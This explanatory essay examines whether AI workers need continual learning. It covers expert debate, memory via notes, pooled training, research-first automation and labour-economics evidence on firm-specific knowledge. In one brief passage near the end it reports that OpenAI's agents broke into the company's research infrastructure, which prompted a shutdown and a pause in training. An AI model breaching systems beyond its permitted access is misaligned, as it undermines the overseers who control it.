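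Mechanize used the idea of replication again in GBA Eval, a test it released in May 2026. The test gives an agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that behaves like Nintendo's Game Boy Advance handheld console, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Environments have also become richer. In 2025 Mechanize's founders complained that the standard tool connecting agents to Slack could not even search messages. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes builders combining copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change when the model is halfway through its task.

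### Amodei on whether weights need to change after release

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When Patel put his December dilemma to him, Amodei replied that Anthropic does not aim to cover every skill, just as pre-training does not aim to cover every possible sentence. He recalled that GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, had trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised badly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a rough linear regression. He thought reinforcement learning was repeating this progress, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks.

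He conceded that models need far more data than people. But he thought it misleading to compare a model's training with one person's education, because a person is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random numbers. He placed pre-training and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime of learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a model can learn inefficiently during training and still learn quickly afterwards.

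His main argument is that broad training gives a model far more knowledge than any person has, and the context window lets it pick up the rest. He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. Together these "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners and full use of a computer, though he said he did not know for sure. He was more confident that existing methods would earn trillions of dollars, and said of learning on the job that "you get most of the way there without it".

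Amodei's evidence came from programming. He said Claude Code customers seldom complain that the model has not spent a year at their company. Patel answered that programmers are unusual because their code already serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the code teaches a model what a new engineer takes six months to learn, he argued, then learning on the job can happen in the context window. Both were right about programming, but the exchange leaves open how many other jobs have anything like a codebase. A firm's ledger, for example, records what the owner booked but little about why.

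Patel's test case was a video editor, and Amodei proposed that the model find the context itself. It would watch earlier interviews, read reactions to them online, study the history of edits and question Patel and his staff. To do this, it would have to be very good at operating a computer. Amodei said that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, had risen from perhaps 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter. His hunch, at about even odds, was that within one to three years an AI with six months on the job would be as good as a human editor with the same experience. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six leading models on its own staff's work and that none had met its standard for an employee.

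This case depends heavily on the size of the context window. A person who reads 250 words a minute reads a million tokens in about 50 hours, so six months of full-time reading is about 20 million tokens. An agent may fill its window faster, because the window also has to hold screen contents, tool results and the agent's own reasoning. Patel pointed out that windows had grown little in two years and that users noticed models getting worse as the windows filled up. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model has to keep stored values for everything it has read in the memory of its chips, which is expensive, and a model trained on short contexts will do badly when a company serves it with long ones. Patel suggested that training on long contexts would leave a lab with fewer examples for the same computing budget, but he did not pursue the point.

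Amodei also said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and he named longer context as one way to do it, which here means in-context learning in a session that never has to end. His position is therefore compatible with Patel's claim that a worker must accumulate experience over months. He disputes only that the weights have to change for this to happen. He acknowledged that success is less certain where nobody can check the result, as in planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he said models already generalize a good deal from checkable tasks to others.

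### Automating office work one task at a time

In May 2025, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas made a case for automation that does not depend on models generalising well. He said in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that even if no better learning method ever arrived, "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided developers have enough of the right kinds of data. He was supporting Trenton Bricken's five-year forecast, which allowed for having to "hand spoon" every task to the model. Both men thought algorithms were progressing well, and Douglas was describing what would happen if that progress stopped.

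When Patel asked what data he meant, Douglas imagined a model pre-trained on recordings of "every screen in America". After seeing that much ordinary office work, it could begin with harder exercises whose results come late but are clear, such as whether a website stays up and people like it. A less prepared model would almost never succeed at these, so it would need feedback every few steps, and somebody would have to design that feedback. Douglas acknowledged that progress would be slower in some fields, since a biology experiment takes as long as the cells take to grow.

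This is a different argument from Amodei's, and it could be right even if his is wrong. But the recordings belong to employers, who would have to hand over their internal work, and Douglas did not discuss this obstacle. Douglas himself said earlier in the same conversation that he would prefer models to learn on the job, and he expected this to start within a year or two. He left open whether text notes would be enough or whether developers would have to update the weights for each use. He said the industry had so far tried only notes.

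### One training run for every user

Both arguments draw on the fact that a laboratory can train a model once and then run as many copies as it likes, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) noted in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. A leading model trains on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running copy needs a few dozen. Because every copy benefits from the same training, it makes sense to spend far more on training one model than anybody would spend on educating one person. Erdil and Besiroglu inferred that a laboratory that doubles its computing power more than doubles its output (increasing returns), because it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model.

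Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, applied the same idea to paying for skills. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, contrasted filing a tax return with teaching a model to file tax returns. People and companies pay for the first millions of times over, and a developer pays for the second once. (In practice the developer pays again whenever tax law changes.)

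Wages total about $18 trillion a year in America and around $60 trillion worldwide, according to Mechanize's launch announcement, which thezvi quoted in *You Better Mechanize*. If a laboratory spent $100 billion on data and environments, that would equal just over half a percent of one year's American wages. But total wages are a poor guide to the value of automating any single task, since many tasks are specific to one employer.

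The founders' argument about variety matters most here. If training in many environments gives a model a general skill at picking up local tasks, a laboratory can pay for that skill once and sell it to everybody. The biologist in Patel's example would then need only to brief the model shortly on the macrophage task. If the training gives the model only the skills it practised, the saving applies only to skills that many employers share.

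Foody described a project in which a hundred people looked for mistakes by a leading agent as it used a software tool. At first all of them found some easily, but six months later only 20 could. The project then gave the agent more tools and set it tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could find mistakes again. Foody concluded that people will have work teaching AI as long as they can do tasks that agents cannot. The result also suggests that the agent's improvement on familiar tasks in that period did not carry over very far to longer ones. However, this is one company's informal account, without details of the model or the training in between, so it cannot settle how far such gains spread.

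### Who stands to gain

Most people making this case earn money from environments or from models. Mechanize and Mercor sell environments to laboratories. Amodei and Douglas work for Anthropic, which buys such products and benefits if customers and investors believe its present methods will mostly be enough. Labelbox, another vendor of reinforcement learning tasks, sponsored the episode with Amodei.

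However, people's interests do not always match their side of the debate. Mechanize lists both Douglas and Patel as investors, so Patel has money in a company whose products he thinks are insufficient. Vendors would also lose business if environments worked as well as the founders hope, because a model that could learn any job after release would need few new environments.

Google's interest in Mechanize made these holdings more valuable, at least on paper. The company had raised $9.1 million earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), which relayed Business Insider's reporting. In August it was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, under which Google would license its technology non-exclusively and some of its staff would move to evaluating and developing Google's models. Besiroglu's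 LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind from August, IT之家 reported. The price does not help to decide between Patel and the founders, because a laboratory would want these people whether it expected varied environments to produce a general learner or expected to keep building environments skill by skill for years.

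## Three other routes: written memory, pooled learning, and automating AI research first

Patel and the Mechanize founders both want an AI worker that keeps learning after it starts a job, but they disagree about how to get one. Other writers doubt that each copy of a model has to learn this way. Some expect models to keep what they learn at work in written notes. Others expect laboratories to gather experience from thousands of copies and train the next model on it. Still others want to automate AI research first and leave the learning problem to the automated researchers.

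### Notes in place of changed weights

In June 2025 Lambert wrote that true continual learning would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough. Two months later, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that AI progress did not depend on continual learning. He called the problem a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that absorbs researchers because it is fascinating. He wrote that if developers simply keep scaling their systems, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

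The two essays are consistent because the June one is about a model that updates its own weights, while the August one is about the whole system, including its memory. Even in June, he wrote on Interconnects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could serve much of the same purpose, since the model can look up an earlier correction and avoid repeating the mistake. In August he compared AI developers to engineers who want to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737 and have stopped trying to build a bird. Language models reason, though not as people do, and he expected the same to be true of their learning. He had already found ChatGPT's memory much improved, and he thought stronger models would make it seem magical within 18 months.

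Lambert also quoted François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles, asking Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. One difference is how long the result lasts. A model can adapt to a building firm's ledger in an afternoon and lose what it worked out by the next morning, unless something stored it. So Lambert's case depends on the memory as well as on how quickly the model adapts.

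Lambert was also answering a narrower question than Patel's, whether the lack of continual learning holds back AI progress. He thinks existing models already count as AGI, and that helping workers may be a better aim than replacing them. A reader could accept all of this and still agree with Patel that such a system won't take over the bookkeeper's job. Lambert also had a political reason for preferring notes. He thought a capable model that adapted to each user in private conversation, as TikTok's feed does with videos, would give its owner a dangerous amount of influence.

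Greenblatt sees only a difference of degree between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work, and thought it very plausible that better on-the-job learning would grow out of in-context learning. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* also treats very long context as a way to address the problem, but accepts that models probably need to keep acquiring knowledge to be truly useful.

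*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a model would learn on the job by writing notes. After each task, the model writes short memories, such as the fact that a company prefers to communicate in German, and longer documentation of what it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window in every later session. The documentation is stored on disk, and a memory records its location.

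Writing a good memory is hard. The model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack, which means separating what it has just read from what was already in its weights. It then has to predict how the fresh copy will respond to the note. Early chat products often stored irrelevant facts, and some models kept mentioning them where they did not belong.

The essay proposes training this skill with reinforcement learning. The grader would score an attempt only after the model had written its notes and fresh copies had used them on further tasks. About 89 percent of those tasks would be similar to the original, 10 percent unrelated and 1 percent identical. The reward would combine the scores of all the copies and subtract a small penalty for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks would teach copies to ignore notes that don't apply, and the penalty would stop the model from writing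 everything down. The proposal was only a sketch, and the writer had not tried it.

The essay then estimates how long the space would last. If a model has a window of one million tokens and needs half of it for the current task, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. The essay assumes that by then the developer will have released a better model, which will inherit the notes and compress them. A thousand tokens a day would be enough for many jobs, and the space would then last 500 days. A rule like the one about van repairs takes perhaps 20 tokens, so 500,000 tokens would hold 25,000 such rules, more than a small building firm is likely to need.

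Notes also carry over when a better model comes out, whereas a customer who has altered a model's weights to suit one business must repeat that work on the new model.

The weak point of written memory is skill. According to the essay, notes supply information, but ability improves only with the next general model. That model may still lack skills that only one employer needs, such as the sense Patel's editors had for a good clip. No laboratory is likely to train its next model on the tastes of one podcast's listeners. How many jobs depend on such skills is an empirical question that can't be settled by the arithmetic about tokens.

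### A thousand copies learning one job

A reader commenting on Patel's December 2025 essay suggested that varied environments might produce agents able to adapt to new work, and offered another route in case they did not. Patel's test is whether one copy of a model learns as a person does, but the reader proposed counting the laboratory and all its agents as a single learner, a "corporation-within-a-corporation". Agents would send back records of their work. Other agents would study the records, talk to customers and find out which missing skill was causing trouble. They would then build environments for that skill, doing the work of thousands of engineers, and update the model that every copy runs on. The reader argued that the collective would learn new jobs faster than a person even if each copy needed 1,000 times more data.

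Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person becomes competent at handling insurance claims after six months, or about 1,000 hours, and the model needs a million hours. One copy working day and night would take 114 years, but a thousand copies would take 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks. If the laboratory then spent two months building environments, retraining and testing, it would still finish before the person became competent. Every copy would then have the skill, including copies at insurers that had supplied no data.

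Closing a firm's monthly books is a less favourable case. Suppose a new bookkeeper masters the month-end close after doing six, so the model needs 6,000. A thousand copies at a thousand firms see 1,000 closes a month, so together they need six months, as long as the bookkeeper. Working through the night doesn't help, because each firm closes its books only once a month. With 10,000 firms, they would need one month. Either way, at most six of those closes would come from the building firm. Pooled training would teach the model that suppliers sometimes send invoices twice, but the model would still have to learn about this particular timber supplier by other means.

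The reader conceded that some skills are out of reach. A laboratory could not learn to win a war this way, because it cannot send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same goes for a merger between two large companies or a central bank's response to a financial crisis. Lambert had made the related point on Interconnects that reinforcement learning has succeeded where a model can try similar problems many times in parallel, which is possible less often as problems get harder. Even a large amount of data can include very few examples of a rare event. A thousand copies approving loans in the same year might make a million decisions, but those decisions would cover one recession at most.

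Patel accepts that AI agents could pool what they learn, but he expects diminishing returns. In the December essay he passed on Millidge's suggestion that agents will do specialised jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. Patel thought the first thousand consultant agents would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would notice something important that all the others had missed. He used this to argue that no single laboratory would dominate the market. Diminishing returns would both help and hinder automation, since agents would learn the common parts of a job early and the rare cases slowly. Patel and Millidge also assume that each agent can learn by itself, whereas the reader's version has to work when the agents cannot.

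*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that pooled learning should not be called continual learning, even if it produces very powerful coding agents. Its example is Anthropic collecting successful Claude Code sessions and training a new model on them every month, which might produce such agents. In the broad sense of the term, the laboratory would be learning on the job. But a customer who corrected the agent would have to wait for the next release, which might not include the correction. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. In pooled learning, the laboratory's pipeline has to do both, and people currently do much of that work.

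Customers also have to hand over the records. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that the most successful sales pitch to businesses is a promise never to train on their data, because that data often protects them from competitors. It suggests that an AI company could either pay a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares, or train a version of its model that works only for that firm. The second option protects the data but gives up the speed of pooling it across firms.

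### Letting AI researchers solve the learning problem

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote about data mainly to defend a different order of events, in which AI research is automated before most other work. In this scenario, AI companies keep scaling until their systems match people at AI research. Those systems then improve AI software very quickly inside a data centre, which Forethought calls a *software intelligence explosion*, and produce a learning method that needs about as little data as a person does, or less. AI companies gather data on ordinary jobs only after that. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would supply about 300 years of experience. If a skill is specific to one role, the AI would shadow the person in that role like an apprentice. Forethought guesses that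 in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

Much of Patel's argument still holds under this plan. The AI that eventually takes the bookkeeper's job learns it from a small amount of messy experience, as he says it must. Training environments have to cover little besides AI research. The disagreement is over whether AI systems that can't learn this way could invent AI that can.

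Patel thinks this plan is very implausible. In December he compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. People have struggled to find the algorithm for general intelligence for most of a century, and he could not see how a million copies of an automated researcher would find it if they lacked a child's ability to learn.

The same reader replied that the copies only need to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and in a few years AI writes nearly all the code and helps analyse experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years could shrink to one to three.

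That reply answers the charge of absurdity, since people often build things that can do what they cannot. But it assumes that research becomes about five times faster, which is a lot to expect from automating coding. If writing code takes half the time between an idea and a finished improvement, and agents reduce that time to zero, research goes only twice as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a process. To make research five times faster, agents would have to eliminate four fifths of the total time, including much of the time researchers spend choosing ideas and waiting for experiments.

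Research on sample efficiency suits automation in one respect, because agents can test a new learning method on unfamiliar tasks, count how many examples it needs, and repeat the test in parallel as often as they like. It is much harder for them to practise judging which small results justify an expensive large run.

Greenblatt thinks AI will probably do all AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job, because he expects automation to arrive less suddenly than it would if human-level learning came first. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as well as a person from each example, with the same amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once.

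It is unclear whether a learning method developed on simulated tasks would work in a real office. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm, learned both games. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for text but also worked for images and sound. The best of these examples is the human brain, which evolved for hunting but can learn string theory. AlphaZero learned games with perfect simulators and clear winners, so its success does not show that a method will work in a job that has neither.

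Forethought also describes an obstacle it calls the *paradigm tax*. Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such library will exist, and a model that learns poorly from a few documents will understand the new architecture less well than the Transformer. AI could write the library itself, though that would take resources. Forethought thinks the paradigm tax and a shortage of better-than-human examples will slow the explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if together they more than doubled its length.

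It is much less confident that AI research can be automated in the first place. There is plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, laboratories may have to build training environments for most parts of AI research, or record researchers' screens. Patel's complaint about tedious training loops would then apply to AI research too, although automating it was meant to avoid the need for them.

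### AI research by AI in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

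By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and is a poor measure of how many researchers they could replace. Agents can also run for hours without producing anything useful.

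The other measurements in the post are more relevant to Patel's doubt. Agents' success rate rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. The company expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures. All the measurements come from OpenAI, which used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded.

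Anthropic's reports are similar. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of Claude's code had become the constraint, and the company cited Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people still decide the direction. It suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more, and it considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. This forecast is compatible with Patel's doubt, since people would still choose which ideas to pursue.

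Economists have asked whether such gains feed on themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find better algorithms. Three quantities determine whether this loop speeds up with no growth in staff or computing. Let *a* be the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when efficiency rises by 1 percent and the models' own help stays the same. It is usually below 1, because the easy ideas go first. Let *b* be the change in that rate when models become 1 percent more capable, and *c* the change in capability when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

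*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

If *a* and *c* were both 0.5, for example, *b* would have to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated from engineers' reported gains that the actual increase per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they thought it was rising. They called this a rough estimate and stressed that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

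The research-first plan could still work if the result is below the threshold. The reader's reply to Patel needs research to run several times faster for a few years, so a boost that later fades could be enough if the missing method is not far off. Cunningham and colleagues raise a different problem. AI could become very good at the narrow work of improving AI algorithms without improving much at the broader tasks that businesses pay for. The plan needs this narrow skill to produce a general learning method, and their model does not settle whether it would. They add that algorithmic progress has always relied on growing amounts of computing for experiments.

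Laboratories may also choose to go slower. On 20 July, after its agents broke into its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it uses to run training environments and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, over a possible danger in cyber attacks. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI published these figures, its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

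## How much of a worker's value is knowledge of one organisation

Patel thinks people are useful mainly for what they learn on the job, and much of that is about one employer. Amodei thinks a capable model could absorb most of it by reading. Neither has measured how much of a worker's value depends on knowing one organisation. Labour economists have tried to measure this for decades, mostly to explain why pay rises with years of service and why people who lose a job often earn less for years afterwards.

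In 1962 the economist Gary Becker divided skills by where they are useful. *General human capital*, such as double-entry bookkeeping, makes a worker more productive at many employers. *Firm-specific human capital*, such as knowing about the timber supplier's duplicate invoices, makes her more productive at her present employer than elsewhere.

Two other ideas help to explain why such knowledge is hard to move. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how they recognise a face. In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends largely on *local knowledge* of particular times and places, which is so scattered and changes so fast that no central planner could collect it. Tacit, local and firm-specific knowledge overlap only in part. The building firm's rule about van repairs is firm-specific and local,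 but it isn't tacit, because the owner can state it. A surgeon's touch is tacit but general, because she can use it at any hospital.

### What pay shows

If knowing an organisation makes people more productive, some of the gain should appear in their pay. Becker expected employers and workers to share the gain, because a worker with no share would have little reason to stay. Economists have therefore tried to estimate how much ten years with one employer adds to pay, beyond what ten years of work anywhere would add.

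Long-serving employees earn much more than recent hires, but this is partly because good workers and people who suit their jobs tend to stay longer, and they would have earned more anyway. Economists call the resulting error in simple comparisons *heterogeneity bias*. Following the same people over time removes some of it, but someone who stays in a job for a year gains a year of both service and general experience, so we can't tell from her pay rise alone which one caused it.

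In *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, Topel (1991) took the pay growth of workers who stayed with their employer and subtracted the estimated value of general experience, which he based on the starting pay of people entering new jobs. He found that ten years with one employer raised the typical American man's wage by over 25 percent, and he considered this a lower bound.

In *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, Altonji and Shakotko (1985) had instead compared a worker's length of service at each point with her average over the whole job. This difference doesn't depend on her ability or how well the job suits her, since both stay the same throughout the job. They found that ten years with an employer raised wages by only about 7 percent. They attributed most pay growth over a career to general experience and to "job shopping", or changing employers until one finds a job that fits.

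Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, re-examined the data behind both estimates to find out why they were so far apart. Topel had paired wages from one year with length of service from another, used a separate survey to remove the general rise in wages over time, and used a different statistical method from Altonji and Shakotko's. Altonji and Williams estimated that ten years of seniority raises wages by about 12 percent, and they thought even this was probably too high because of how all three studies measured wages. *The Effects of Labor Market Experience, Job Seniority, and Job Mobility* re-estimates the figure and also finds that it is probably above Altonji and Shakotko's and far below what simple comparisons give.

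Suppose an employee earns $50,000 after ten years at one organisation. A newcomer with the same ability and total experience would earn $40,000 or less on Topel's estimate, about $44,800 on Altonji and Williams's, and about $46,800 on Altonji and Shakotko's. The two estimates with the smaller pay gaps are better supported, and they suggest that an experienced outsider already has most of what employers pay for.

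Some of the remaining gap may come from knowledge of the industry rather than of the employer. When *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* accounts for a worker's total years in the same industry, the return to years with one employer almost vanishes, though the result varies by occupation. A bookkeeper who moves from one building firm to another already knows about retentions, subcontractors' tax and late site receipts. Such knowledge favours training in advance, since all building firms could share the cost of teaching a model their trade.

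However, pay is an imperfect guide to what a worker can do. An employer doesn't have to pay fully for a skill that no other employer wants. Pay can also rise with length of service for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a firm rewarding people for staying. Measuring output directly is a better test.

### What workers produce as they settle in

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses unusually clean data from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, mostly at customers' homes. Fitters work alone, and the company's computers recorded how many windscreens each one installed. The study followed 1,225 new hires for up to 19 months in 1994 and 1995, while the company was moving from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. It compared each fitter only with himself at different times, so the departure of weak fitters could not be mistaken for improvement.

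Output was 53 percent higher after a year than at the start, but a given worker's hourly pay did not rise over the whole period. Pay rose steeply with service when different hourly workers were compared, but only because lower-paid people left. That comparison shows heterogeneity bias within a single company, and the flat pay of individual workers shows that people can learn a lot on the job without being paid more.

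A newcomer therefore produced about 35 percent less in his first month than he would a year later. But part of that gap came from learning to fit windscreens, a skill that is useful at any windscreen company. Shaw and Lazear could not separate this skill from knowledge of Safelite because they had no data from other firms. Some of the rise in output may also have come from greater effort. The 35 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on what knowing the company was worth in this job. Shaw and Lazear warned that learning is probably slower and continues for longer in more complex work.

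Safelite's fitters also learned quickly. *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008), the published version of the study, finds that their output rose most steeply in the first eight months. The economist Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved greatly in their first few months but not noticeably after six. These findings fit the common remark, which Patel repeats, that a new employee needs about six months to become useful, although the fitters were installing windscreens from their first month.

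The pay studies compare established employees with newcomers who will learn the job, so they don't measure how much would be lost with an AI system that never learned on the job. When a newcomer catches up within a year, little output is lost over a career. If output at Safelite had risen in a straight line, a new fitter would have lost the equivalent of about two months of an experienced fitter's work, once. A fitter who stayed at his first-month level would lose about four months' work every year. The small pay premium for ten years of service is therefore compatible with a large loss for a worker who never learns anything about the employer. Advocates of on-the-job learning can fairly say that local knowledge may still be important, and that the pay studies show only how easily people acquire it.

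### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

The Safelite study could not separate skill at the job from knowledge of the firm. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. These data offer a way to separate the two, because about 30 percent of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals in an average quarter.

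They estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital, adjusting for how ill the patient was and for the past results of the surgeon and the hospital. They then tested whether that chance fell when the surgeon had recently done more operations at the same hospital, and whether it fell when she had done more elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in volume at the same hospital was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points, against an average predicted risk of 1.8 percent. An increase of the same size at other hospitals was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

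These are among the most thoroughly trained workers, with up to seven years of hospital training after medical school, yet extra practice helped them only at the hospital where they did it. A model trained in a great many environments might eventually be in the same position, gaining little from more general practice but still having things to learn at each workplace.

The effect was moderate, though. Huckman and Pisano calculated what would happen if a surgeon who did 60 percent of her operations at one hospital and 40 percent at another moved them all to the first. Her patients' adjusted death rate would fall from 3.00 percent to about 2.68 percent. For a surgeon who split her work 90 to 10, the rate would fall only to 2.92 percent. A newcomer would thus do measurably worse than an equally skilled surgeon who knew the hospital well, but she would keep most of her performance. Still, 0.32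 points is about one extra death in every 300 operations, so even a small share of performance that depends on the organisation can matter a great deal when mistakes are serious.

Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. One is familiarity, as when a team that has worked together for a long time operates with very little talking. The other is influence, as when a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients gets its best nurses and anaesthetists. To test for influence, they added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the calculation. Volume at the same hospital still seemed to help, but the difference between its effect and that of volume elsewhere was no longer statistically clear. In the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), they leaned towards familiarity but called the evidence for it preliminary. To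 the extent that influence explains the advantage, it comes from standing in the organisation, which an AI system cannot gain by learning unless people there choose to grant it.

### What happens when a worker dies

Economists can also study how easily employers replace workers. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to find about 34,000 small firms where a worker died unexpectedly. They excluded workers who had recently been in hospital or on long sick leave, and compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died. If firms could easily hire equally good replacements, a death should not affect what they pay their other workers.

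After a worker died, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the person who died. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their work had depended on that person. In the study's economic model, replacing the dead worker would have to cost between 65 and 278 percent of that worker's annual salary to produce these pay changes. In surveys, hiring and training costs usually come to about one month's pay.

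This means that a newcomer of equal ability can't fully replace the worker straight away, even if she arrives with the right skills. But besides the value of knowing the firm, the estimate includes the cost of finding a replacement and keeping the remaining staff, and it depends on the model. Jäger and colleagues found larger effects where few people nearby had the dead worker's occupation. That part of the cost reflects a shortage of general skill, which an AI with that skill could remove because it would be available everywhere at once. A small firm would no longer have to wait months for a qualified bookkeeper to apply, but it would still have to tell the AI about the timber supplier.

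The studies do not support the strongest version of Patel's claim. An experienced outsider of equal ability brings most of an established worker's value, at least in the jobs they measured. But the studies also suggest that general skill alone is not enough. In work ranging from windscreen fitting to heart surgery, people perform better after time in the same organisation, and employers behave as if losing established workers is expensive.

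### Passing the knowledge on

How much of this knowledge an AI needs to learn for itself depends partly on whether someone else can supply it. The best evidence that software can capture some of it comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company gave its agents an assistant, based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

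Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30 percent more. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The assistant seems to have worked by spreading the best agents' practices. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that such systems can learn tacit skills from examples, even when nobody has written those skills down as instructions. Agents also learned from the suggestions. When the software failed and offered none, agents who had used it still did better than they had before getting it, and those who had followed its suggestions closely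 gained more.

This weakens the claim that experience cannot be transferred, but it does not show that general training can replace experience. The agents supported one company's products, so they learned both local knowledge and general skill in dealing with annoyed customers. The study does not separate the two. Support chats are also unusually easy to learn from, because the whole job leaves a written record, including whether the customer's problem was solved. The building firm's bookkeeper does much of her work on the telephone, which leaves less of a written record.

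The best agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though their own replies were slightly better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that future versions of the software will then have fewer original answers to learn from and cope less well with new problems. A firm's knowledge has to come from somebody's experience, so a system that only redistributes it will gradually fall behind as products and customers change.

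More recent work looks at AI agents that do the task themselves. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a programming agent that doesn't know how a company runs its systems guesses where to install a new program, invents service names, or follows a standard procedure where the company has its own. Engineers then have to correct it one mistake at a time, explaining things they had never needed to put into words. The paper calls this burden the "institutional knowledge tax". The failed attempts and corrections also use up the agent's context window.

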